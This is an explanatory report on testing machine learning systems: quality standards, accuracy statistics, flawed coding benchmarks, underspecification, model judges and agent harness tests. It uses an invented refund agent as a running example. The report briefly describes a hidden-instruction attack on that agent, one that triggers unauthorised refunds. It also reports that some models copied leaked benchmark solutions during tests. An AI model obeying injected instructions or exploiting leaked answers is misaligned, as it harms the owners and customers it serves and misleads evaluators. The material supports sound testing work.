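# Functional and non-functional testing of machine learning systems: accuracy, performance, security and safety

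## What functional and non-functional testing mean for a learned system

Functional testing checks whether a system gives the right output, or takes the right action, for a given input. Non-functional testing checks how well it does so, for instance how fast, how securely or how safely. Software engineers have drawn this distinction for decades. It applies imperfectly to machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The usual test of such a system is functional. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training, called the held-out test set, and measure the share that the model gets right, which is its accuracy.

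A system can have high accuracy and still fail to meet other requirements. The refund agent, an invented example, is a customer-service program built on a language model (a model that learned from large amounts of text to produce text). It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The word "agent" means that the model acts through software tools, usually over several steps. The refund agent handles 100,000 requests a month, and before launch it passed 460 of 500 test cases, or 92%. Its owner also requires it to answer within 5 seconds in 99% of cases, to get a person's approval before refunding more than $200, and not to obey instructions that someone has hidden in a customer's message. The 92% is not evidence about response time, and it is evidence about hidden instructions only if some of the 500 cases contained them.

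### Requirements, tests and oracles

A requirement states a condition that a system has to meet, and a test exercises all or part of the system to find out whether it does. The test oracle is whatever decides if the test passes or fails. In ordinary software, an oracle is often easy to find. If a shop charges 8% sales tax, a tester can work out that the tax on $50.00 is $4.00, then compare that with what the tax function returns. An answer of $4.10 is a bug, which somebody fixes by changing a line of code. A non-functional requirement might be that the same function return within a millisecond, and a tester would use a clock as the oracle.

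Nobody can write down the rule a learned program should follow. If engineers could state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, they would not need to train a model to find pedestrians. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) treats this "oracle problem" as one of the field's central difficulties. Testers use labelled examples in place of the missing specification. People judge the right answer for each example, and companies often buy these judgements from labelling firms. The tests are therefore only as reliable as the labels, and reported bugs turn out to be false alarms more often than in conventional software.

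Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model *h* as a probability:

E(h) = Pr[ h(x) = c(x) ], with x drawn from D

Here D is the distribution of future data, h(x) is the model's output for the input x, and c(x) is the true label. Future data is not available, so testers use accuracy on the held-out test set to estimate E(h).

This kind of definition changes what a functional requirement can be. One wrong answer is enough to show that the tax function is broken, but in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) argue that wrong answers from a learned model are tolerable as long as their share stays within some statistical bound. They also point out that when a model gets one input wrong, it usually fails in the same way on many nearly identical inputs, and that developers repair a model by retraining it on more data instead of editing code as ordinary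 programmers would.

A fault in a learned system can be in more places than in ordinary software. It may be in the training data, the training program or the underlying library. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, add that a learned component can give different outputs for the same input in consecutive runs, so even repeating a test may not show whether there is a fault.

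### The quality characteristics of ISO/IEC 25010 and 25059

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standard 25010, which lists the quality characteristics of a software product. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) has nine. Engineers commonly treat functional suitability as functional and the other eight as non-functional. Safety is new in this edition. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, defines it as avoiding harm to people, business, software, property or the environment.

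A companion standard, 25059, adapts the list to AI systems. Its first edition came out in 2023, and a second is in draft. The right-hand column below follows the arrangement in *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) version of that draft.

| Characteristic in 25010 | What it covers | New or changed for AI in 25059 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functions that meet users' needs, with accurate results | Functional adaptability (new); functional correctness (changed) |
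| Performance efficiency | Response time, throughput, capacity, use of resources | Environmental sustainability (new in the draft) |
| Compatibility | Exchanging information and sharing an environment with other products | None |
| Interaction capability | How well users can operate the product and learn to do so | User controllability and transparency (new) |
| Reliability | Working for a specified time without interruptions and failures | Robustness (new) |
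| Security | Protecting data and withstanding attack | Intervenability (new) |
| Maintainability | Ease of modifying the product | None |
| Flexibility | Ease of adapting the product to other environments | None |
| Safety | Avoiding harm | None |

Robustness here is the degree to which a system keeps its functional correctness under any circumstances, including unfamiliar, invalid or adversarial inputs. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. The draft puts intervenability under security, which is slightly odd, and adds nothing specific to AI under safety.

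In the first edition of 25059, ISO/IEC (2023) keep the older definition of functional correctness, correct results with the needed degree of precision, but add a warning that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". They explain that probabilistic methods come with an expected error rate, so testers have to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. They also mention that functional correctness can trade off against speed and robustness. A tester who works from this standard cannot treat a single wrong answer as proof of a defect. Whoever sets the requirement has to decide how many wrong answers are too many.

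The first edition of 25059 lacks a safety characteristic because it appeared in June 2023 and builds on the 2011 version of 25010, which had none. The version of 25010 with safety came out that November. According to the European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), Europe's standards bodies adopted the text of 25059 without modification in August 2024. The second edition would add safety by aligning 25059 with the newer list of characteristics. It would also add a quality model for AI services, such as the support an organisation gets for its AI system.

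Voting on the draft ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft with voting closed, due to replace the 2023 edition. However, arc42 lists it as a final draft in one entry and as the 2026 edition in another, while CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. It seems safest to treat the 2023 edition as in force until ISO lists the new one as published.

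### Where the line falls

Researchers who apply the functional/non-functional distinction to machine learning disagree about the two properties they study most, accuracy and robustness.

Zhang and colleagues put correctness among the functional requirements and robustness among the non-functional ones, together with efficiency, fairness and interpretability. Their reason for robustness is convention: software engineers generally class it that way. They start from a standard engineering definition, the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions, and turn it into a formula:

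r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

E(S) is the correctness of the system, and E(δ(S)) is its correctness after a disturbance δ to the data, the learning program or the framework. A model that gets 92% right on clean photographs and 80% on blurred ones loses 12 percentage points. Both figures come from the same kind of labelled test, so it is a little strange to count only one of them as functional.

Ghamizi and colleagues avoid that oddity by sorting requirements according to what the tester has to look at. A requirement is functional if the tester can check it by comparing predictions with expected values. Correctness, robustness and generalisation are therefore functional, while privacy and efficiency are not. By generalisation they mean correct behaviour on data that differs slightly from the training data. The rule is easy to apply and works well for an image classifier, but it works less well for agents.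 When the refund agent obeys a hidden instruction, the tester again sees an output that differs from the expected one, so the rule would classify many security failures as functional failures.

De Martino and Palomba (2023), in *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, a review of the research literature, go furthest and list accuracy as non-functional, in a separate class. They do so because earlier papers had done the same and because they preferred to be conservative. They also rely on a common definition of a non-functional requirement as a criterion for judging how a system operates, as opposed to a specific behaviour. Accuracy fits this definition because it measures how good the predictions are rather than specifying a function the system must offer.

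The appeal to earlier papers is weak. The argument from the definition has some merit, because "this customer is owed a refund" and "at least 90% of requests get the right action" are different kinds of statement, and only the first describes a behaviour. But if the definition were applied consistently, a learned system would have very few functional requirements, because almost every sensible requirement on its outputs is a rate.

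Requirements engineers had doubts about the category of non-functional requirements well before machine learning made those doubts pressing. Martin Glinz's *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) found no agreed definition and showed that wording alone can change how a requirement is classified. "The system shall prevent unauthorised access to customer data" looks like a quality requirement, but it becomes a functional one if it is reworded to say that the database must admit only users with a valid name and password, even though the underlying need is the same. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (2016), Jonas Eckhardt and colleagues examined 530 requirements labelled non-functional in 11 industrial specifications. They found that most described system behaviour, and concluded that teams could handle many of them much like functional requirements.

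That criticism is largely right, and "non-functional" is a poor category for marking a deep difference, but it is useful for asking which tests are missing. From here on, a functional requirement states what a system must do, meaning which output or action is right for a given input. A non-functional requirement states how well, how fast, how securely or how safely the system must do it. Accuracy (for an agent, the task success rate) measures functional behaviour, and robustness counts as non-functional, as it does for Zhang and colleagues. Fairness, privacy and interpretability often count as non-functional too, and De Martino and Palomba include all three. Each has a large literature of its own, so among non-functional properties this report mainly covers performance, security and safety.

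### Performance, functional safety and testing

"Performance" is the most confusing term. Machine learning researchers say that a model performs well when it is often right. Software engineers use the word for time, throughput and resources, and the 25010 list uses "performance efficiency" in that sense. In 25059, ISO/IEC prefer "functional correctness" when they mean that a model is right, and discuss the choice of term in an annex. Yet the ISO committee's list includes a draft standard on "performance measurement" for classification and similar tasks, where "performance" again means correctness. De Martino and Palomba use both senses in one table. They define performance as acting within time or throughput bounds, but define robustness as a model's ability to maintain its performance, which can hardly mean speed. In this report, "performance" means only speed, throughput, cost and resource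 use.

"Functional safety" is an older engineering term for protection against harm caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor that stops a car from braking. Despite its name, it is a safety property and therefore non-functional in the sense above. It is also narrower than safety as a whole, because a driverless car whose parts all work as built can still hit an overturned lorry if its model never learned to recognise one. ISO lists one published document on functional safety and AI systems and three more in preparation.

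Marijan and Gotlieb note that machine learning researchers and software testers mean different things by "testing". Machine learning researchers test a model while they are building it, to estimate how accurate its predictions are and to improve them. Software testers evaluate a system's behaviour across a range of qualities, such as correctness, robustness, reliability and efficiency, and they test the learned component together with the components around it. Zhang and colleagues, writing as software testers, left papers on precision, recall and cross-validation out of their survey because they considered these methods already mature, though most machine learning researchers would regard them as the core of testing. So "we tested the model thoroughly" may mean only that the researchers evaluated it on a large held-out test set.

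### Component tests and system tests

A component test examines the model alone, while a system test examines the whole product, including the harness, the ordinary software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its outputs. Engineers can often learn a lot about a conventional program as a whole by testing small units separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that machine learning shifts the difficulty towards the system level, because behaviour emerges from the data, learning program and framework together, and because errors can grow or cancel out as they pass through these components. They also note that tests on stored data cannot reveal problems that arise only in the running application, such as lost data and delayed calls.

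The refund agent could fail at either level without failing at the other. If the model proposes a refund of $350, but code in the harness blocks anything above $200 until a person approves it, the model has made a mistake and the product has still met its requirement. If the model correctly decides on a refund of $40, but the payment service does not respond, the customer gets nothing even though a component test would score the case as a success.

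### The refund agent's requirements, sorted

| Requirement | Kind | What decides pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right action on each request | Functional | The action that a person marked as right for that test case |
| Answer within 5 seconds in 99% of cases | Non-functional: performance | A clock, and a count over many requests |
| Refund no more than $200 without approval | Non-functional: safety | The record of payments and approvals |
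| Do not obey instructions hidden in messages | Non-functional: security | Whether the attacker got what the hidden instruction asked for |

Only some of the requirements allow for failures. At 100,000 requests a month, a success rate of 92% means about 8,000 mishandled requests, if the 500 test cases resemble real traffic, and the time limit permits up to 1,000 slow answers. The owner attached no percentage to the $200 limit or to the rule about hidden instructions, so a single breach of either is a failure to meet the requirement. An average over 500 cases is a poor way to check such a rule, because the score would be the same whether all 40 failures were polite refusals of refunds that customers were owed or one of them was a $5,000 payment.

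The $200 limit is the hardest to classify. Glinz's point applies here, since a tester could write the limit as an ordinary functional case, with a request for $350 as the input and a call for approval as the expected action. It still belongs under safety because its purpose is to cap a loss, whether from an honest misreading or from fraud. The rule about hidden instructions belongs under security because it guards against someone who wants the agent to misbehave. To test it, the tester must first specify what that person wants, knows and can change, which security engineers call a threat model. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to refund $5,000 breaks both rules. A block in the harness would stop that payment, but it would not stop a hidden instruction to refund $199, which an attacker could send repeatedly.

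## How accuracy and other functional behaviour are tested

### The held-out test, step by step

Before training begins, a developer divides the labelled examples into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the developer uses the validation data to choose between versions and adjust settings. If the developer picks the best of twenty versions by their validation scores, the choice partly reflects luck on those examples, so the chosen version's validation score is too high. The developer therefore keeps the test data until those choices are final, then runs the finished model on it, compares each output with its label and counts the matches.

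Zhang and colleagues write the resulting accuracy on m test examples as

Ê(h) = (1/m) Σ I[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where yᵢ is the label of the input xᵢ, and I is 1 if the output matches the label and 0 if it does not. This is an estimate of E(h), the model's true correctness on future data. For the refund agent, m is 500, the matches add up to 460, and the estimate is 0.92.

A different 500 cases would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate this uncertainty for tests of language models. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n cases is

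SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The refund agent's standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.4 points, either side of the 92% score, from 89.6% to 94.4%. At 100,000 requests a month, the agent could be mishandling between 5,600 and 10,400 of them. If its owner required at least 90%, they could not tell from this test whether the agent complies. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

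Some testers get the interval by bootstrapping instead. The procedure in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) draws 1,000 new samples from the test set, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average over many questions.

### What the margin of error leaves out

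The margin of 2.4 points is correct only if the 500 cases are independent, come from the same distribution as real requests, and have correct labels. In practice, each of these conditions often fails.

Test cases frequently come in groups. DROP, a reading test for language models, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the squared standard error:

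SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different cases in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The term is positive when cases in a group tend to succeed or fail together. On DROP, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

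Suppose the refund agent's 500 cases were 100 situations, each in five wordings, and the agent always got all five right or all five wrong. The test would have only 100 independent cases, and the margin would be 5.3 points. Running the same case several times creates the same problem, so *EpiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data analysis that gives each agent three attempts at every task, calculates its intervals over tasks rather than attempts. Treating related results as independent seems to be a common mistake. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

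The condition about distribution is harder to check, because testers rarely draw their cases at random from real use. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, acknowledges this more openly than most. Its intervals treat the questions as a sample of the precise, checkable rules that its author would write, not as a sample of clinical practice. The refund agent's test would have the same limitation if its owner's staff had made up the 500 cases. They would probably write clearer messages than customers do, and no formula can correct for that. Sampling real requests would help, at least until the requests change after release.

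### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A model may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. The best-known recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. In each task, the model gets a real bug report from an open-source Python project and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. The projects are public, so their code and past fixes easily end up in training data.

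*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the benchmark's tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to do so. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, though OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

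OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have. For instance, one set of tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that was not named in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

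OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the tasks it did not audit may contain more. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software. Because faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, it is hard to tell how much a score of 80% reflected a model's ability.

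OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew the recommendation after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that solutions also leaked, with some models copying them from the projects' records of past changes during the test.

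Wrong answer keys also occur outside coding tests. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) traces faulty labels in a medical calculation test to misread patient notes, errors in the scoring formulas and questions that the notes could not answer. A model that rightly declined to answer one of these unanswerable questions would lose a point. Such errors also spread, because test builders reuse older tests. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven tests. The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. Of the 200 questions that looked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label.

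The answer key can still be right when most models disagree with it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flags questions in cybersecurity tests when at least half of the models choose the same answer and the key marks it wrong. An automated check of these questions found that the key was right in 65.4% of them and wrong in 23.8%.

Adding more cases from the same source reduces sampling error but does not correct bad labels. If 15 of the refund agent's 40 failures turned out to be labelling mistakes, its score would rise to 95%, outside the original interval. The owner would also need to check some of the 460 passes, because a wrong label can make a failure count as a pass.

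### Comparing two versions

Developers mostly use accuracy to choose between models. Suppose a new version of the refund agent gets 470 of the same 500 cases right, or 94%, up from 92%. If the owner treats the two scores as separate measurements, the 2-point improvement has a margin of error of 3.2 points, so it could easily be luck.

Miller recommends comparing the versions case by case, since both were tested on the same cases. If the new version fixes 14 of the old failures and introduces 4 new ones, the improvement is still 2 points, but the margin falls to about 1.7, which makes the improvement statistically significant. The margin is smaller because this comparison ignores the 482 cases on which the versions agree.

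Many published rankings omit statistical checks. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for these checks. It re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

The available tools may be part of the reason. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 evaluation harnesses, which are programs that load test questions, run a model on them and calculate scores. (These are different from the harness that connects an agent's model to its tools.) Of the 57, 96.5% can average the results, but only 22.8% can quantify the uncertainty and 8.8% can warn a developer when a score has dropped since the last run. Only 4 can take their test inputs from real traffic. Users may still do the missing calculations elsewhere, but they are easy to skip when the harness doesn't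 include them.

Evaluation software also has bugs. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 problem reports from these projects by cause, using a language model that they had checked against human judgements. In 8.3% of all the reports, and 25.9% of those about the scoring stage, the code ran normally but produced a wrong result. The true frequency may well be higher, because a faulty scoring formula gives a slightly different number instead of crashing, and a user has to notice the difference before anyone can report it.

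### Why accuracy became the standard measure

The field relies heavily on accuracy despite these problems, partly because it reduces a model to a single number that anyone can compare. Zhao and colleagues credit shared test sets, such as ImageNet for image recognition and GLUE for language, with allowing research groups to compare their work under common rules. Miller describes the resulting habit as "highest number is best".

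Accuracy is also cheap to measure. Once a developer has paid to label the examples, testing each new version costs only as much as running it on them. To test whether the refund agent resists fraud, the developer has to keep inventing new frauds.

Finally, accuracy is easy to optimise. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training data, which usually raises its accuracy on the test data, so developers test nearly the same quantity they trained the model to improve. Zhao and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier papers that machine learning advances fastest where checking answers is easy, as in competitive programming, where test suites give instant feedback. If that is right, accuracy is popular partly because optimising it has worked.

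### Models with equal scores that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with the same accuracy on held-out data can behave differently, so high held-out accuracy may not be a sufficient test. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours one of them. If developers select only for held-out accuracy, chance decides which of the equally accurate models they get.

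Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading training set, which D'Amour and colleagues illustrate with a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to rely on the marks too. With underspecification, two models trained with the same data and code can learn to rely on different features.

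To test this, the authors trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, in a similar way. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

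| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor guide to its accuracy on distorted ones. Even copies with the same accuracy made different mistakes, and an average pair disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures.

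Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, and the copies differed little by comparison. They varied more on ObjectNet than on ordinary pictures, about twice as much for ResNet-50 and about five times as much for BiT, but the standard deviation was still half a point or less. A developer who wants to know how well ResNet-50 performs on bad pictures will learn most of it from testing any one copy.

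The medical example in the same paper is perhaps more worrying because the change was less artificial. The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' results varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from familiar types. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have used the ordinary test to choose between them.

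Later experiments support the basic finding. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained image models to tell whether two shapes are the same, and changed only the order of the training examples between runs. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most runs did well on unfamiliar kinds of shape, but one or two out of five did much worse.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how easily a single series of training runs can mislead a developer. In the researchers' original series, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as they added training data, which looked like steady progress. When they repeated the series with three new random seeds, the average error rate did not improve. Across twelve of the new runs, 6.2% of the test questions changed between right and wrong.

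The size of the effect varies. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) compares several image models on a style of picture that they had not trained on. ResNet-50's results varied by 1.32 points between seeds on the new style and by 0.19 on familiar styles. For ConvNeXt-small, a newer model, the figures were 0.15 and 0.09. Each figure comes from only three runs, but a better starting model seems able to remove much of the variation.

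A developer who retrains a model should repeat every test that matters, even if the accuracy has not changed. Claims that one method beats another also need more evidence than the test set alone suggests. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging studies to show that the threshold for such claims rises once variation between random seeds is included.

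### Tests that look beyond the average

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that an application needs. The simplest way is to break the average down by group. For example, the refund agent's 460 successes could be 380 out of 400 requests in English and 80 out of 100 in Spanish. The success rate would then be 95% for English-speaking customers and 80% for Spanish-speaking ones, a difference that can't be seen in the overall score of 92%.

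Other tests are more like ordinary software tests, but they have to allow for outputs that vary randomly. A conventional test checks that the actual output equals the expected one. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that this fails when a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. A tester can instead measure how similar the answer is in meaning to a reference answer, although somebody must then decide how similar it has to be to pass. Another option is to tolerate some failures. In one of the paper's examples, a code-writing model receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function and has to produce working code for at least 95.

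Tolerance checks can give the wrong result. Suppose the refund agent must succeed in at least 95 of 100 independent runs. An agent with a true success rate of 96% will fail this check about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% will pass it about 18% of the time. If a developer reruns a failed check until it passes, almost any agent will eventually pass. More runs, or a wider gap between the rates that count as good and bad, would make the check more reliable.

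#### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer for a single input but it is clear how the answers to two related inputs should compare. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a property that must hold between several inputs and their outputs if the system is correct. The tester changes a source input in a specified way to get a follow-up input, runs the system on both and checks the relation. In the paper's example, a program that classifies film reviews by sentiment should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". If the labels differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct label for either.

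For the refund agent, one relation might be that changing the customer's name doesn't change the decision. Another might be that raising the price of a returned item from $40 to $60 raises a full refund by $20. The main advantage is that a program can generate thousands of pairs of original and changed requests from old requests without anyone labelling them.

The method can miss faults or report false ones. An agent that refuses every request will pass the test with the changed names. The relation may also be wrong. For example, if the film program had a separate label for very positive reviews, "good" and "excellent" should get different labels. Because a language model's output can vary by chance, one violation is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be in ordinary software. Testers can therefore set a maximum share of pairs that may break the relation.

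#### Behavioural test suites

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines checks like these into a suite for language software. The tester lists the abilities that the software needs, such as understanding negation, and writes many short cases for each. Some cases have a known answer. Others check that an irrelevant change, such as a typing error, leaves the output the same, or that a relevant change moves it in the right direction. The tester then calculates a failure rate for each ability. D'Amour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that typing errors and irrelevant changes of wording could cause language models to make mistakes.

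A suite for the refund agent might have sections for late returns, partial refunds and orders with several items. If the agent failed 30% of the partial refund cases, its developer would know to start there, which they could not learn from the 92% figure. But the suite covers only the cases its author thought of. Its failure rates also do not predict how often the agent will fail in use, because the author, not the customers, decided how many cases of each kind to include.

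#### Neuron coverage

Researchers have also tried to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a model. In ordinary software, testers count the lines of code that run during the tests. Neuron coverage is a similar measure for neural networks: the share of a network's internal units that become active on at least one test input. Researchers hope that inputs which activate new units will also reveal new faults.

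There is little evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepXplore, an early tool that searched for inputs with high neuron coverage, found thousands of errors in driving models. However, it found them by giving the same picture to several networks and looking for disagreement, so its success does not show that coverage was responsible.

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on testing neural networks from leading software engineering venues. The methods in 21 of them did not improve the model's correctness, robustness or generalisation. In 19 of those 21 papers, the methods generated new test inputs, and the only measure of the inputs' value was that they raised coverage. This reasoning is circular unless coverage is known to be linked to faults. Code coverage at least identifies lines that no test has run, but a unit in a neural network has no separate function that a tester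 could check, so high neuron coverage is weak grounds for confidence.

### Tests that another model grades

Many outputs are too varied to compare with an answer key. A tester can check from the payment record whether the refund agent paid the right amount, but has to read its reply to judge whether it was polite and accurate. Developers increasingly give this job to a second language model, known as a judge. Zhao and colleagues found that 61.4% of the evaluation programs they studied could set up a judge, and 89.5% supported fixed scoring rules.

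Judges make different mistakes, so the number of errors found in a test set can depend heavily on which judge is used. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a search for labelling errors in a test set of paired chatbot answers, where people had marked the better answer in each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels to be wrong, but when the researchers gave the same pairs to two other models, all three agreed on only 38 errors. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences in how strict the models are about calling a label wrong.

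In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used fixed rules to sort agents' failures into seven types, then asked three language models to sort 150 of the failures independently. At least two of the models chose the same type for 88% of them. Where a comparison was possible, the majority's choice matched the rules in 77% of cases. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so it is unknown whether the rules or the models were wrong where they differed. Even complete agreement would not have shown that the answers were correct, because models with similar training can make the same errors.

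Some simple arithmetic shows what an imperfect judge does to a score. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and also accepts 20% of bad ones. An agent whose true accuracy is 92% would then score 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.20, or 89%. A better agent with a true accuracy of 96% would score 92%, so the judge shrinks a difference of 4 points to 3. If the tester knows the judge's two error rates, the correction is easy:

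true accuracy = (score − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

People have to grade a sample of the answers to find those error rates. The correction also fails if the judge treats the two agents differently, for instance by preferring one agent's longer replies. A judge reduces the amount of human grading, but a tester who does none cannot interpret the score.

### Testing the code around the model

Most of the methods above examine a model's output. An agent also needs a harness, which is ordinary code that developers can test in the usual ways. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test the harness in ten popular open-source agents, including the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw and several coding agents.

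The paper pays particular attention to code that depends on the model's output, defined as every statement in the harness that uses a value from a model call, or that runs only because of such a value, whether directly or through other statements. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads the refund amount from the model's reply, the check against the $200 limit and the call to the payment service. Code that loads the settings at start-up would not count. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines in the ten agents but 32% of the branches, the points where a program chooses between paths.

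Line coverage and the mutation score measure how well a set of tests covers code. Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once during the tests. It identifies untested code, but a line can run without any test checking its result. The mutation score addresses this weakness. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. The score is the share of these artificial faults that cause a test to fail.

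The refund limit shows how tests can achieve complete coverage and still miss a fault. Suppose the harness asks for approval if the amount is greater than $200, and the developer tests it with refunds of $40 and $350. Both branches run, so coverage is complete. If the tool then changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", both tests still pass and miss the artificial fault. Only a test with a refund of exactly $200 would catch it.

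Xiong and colleagues found that the developers' own tests ran an average of 44% of the lines that depend on model output and caught 34% of the artificial faults. The results differed widely among the ten agents, as these five show.

| Agent | Line coverage, model-dependent code | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
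| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 33.6% |

Test suites usually can't reach a mutation score of 100%, because some changes don't affect what a program does. But this can't explain most of the gap, since 38% of the artificial faults were in code that no test ran. The study counted only the automated tests stored with each project, so developers may have run some of this code when they tried their agents on benchmark tasks.

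The authors also examined 700 decision points in the model-dependent code and found that the tests tried every outcome at only 26% and no outcome at half. Coverage was best for code that handles tool calls, which follow a fixed format. It was much worse for code that recovers from errors or coordinates the steps of a task, where a test must first recreate a long and consistent history of events.

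Kimi Code's developers built reusable stand-ins for the model that return scripted replies, along with simulated servers and tools, so tests for unusual situations take less work to write.

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write such tests. It looks up the format and prior state that each part of the harness requires, so that the tests represent situations that could really occur. On 250 bugs that the developers had already fixed, its tests detected 43, while the best existing tools detected 2. HarnessTester missed the other 207 even though it was given the function that contained each bug, so it cannot replace the developers' own tests.

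It was more impressive on the latest versions of the agents, where it found 122 bugs for about $82 in model fees. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the paper was submitted.

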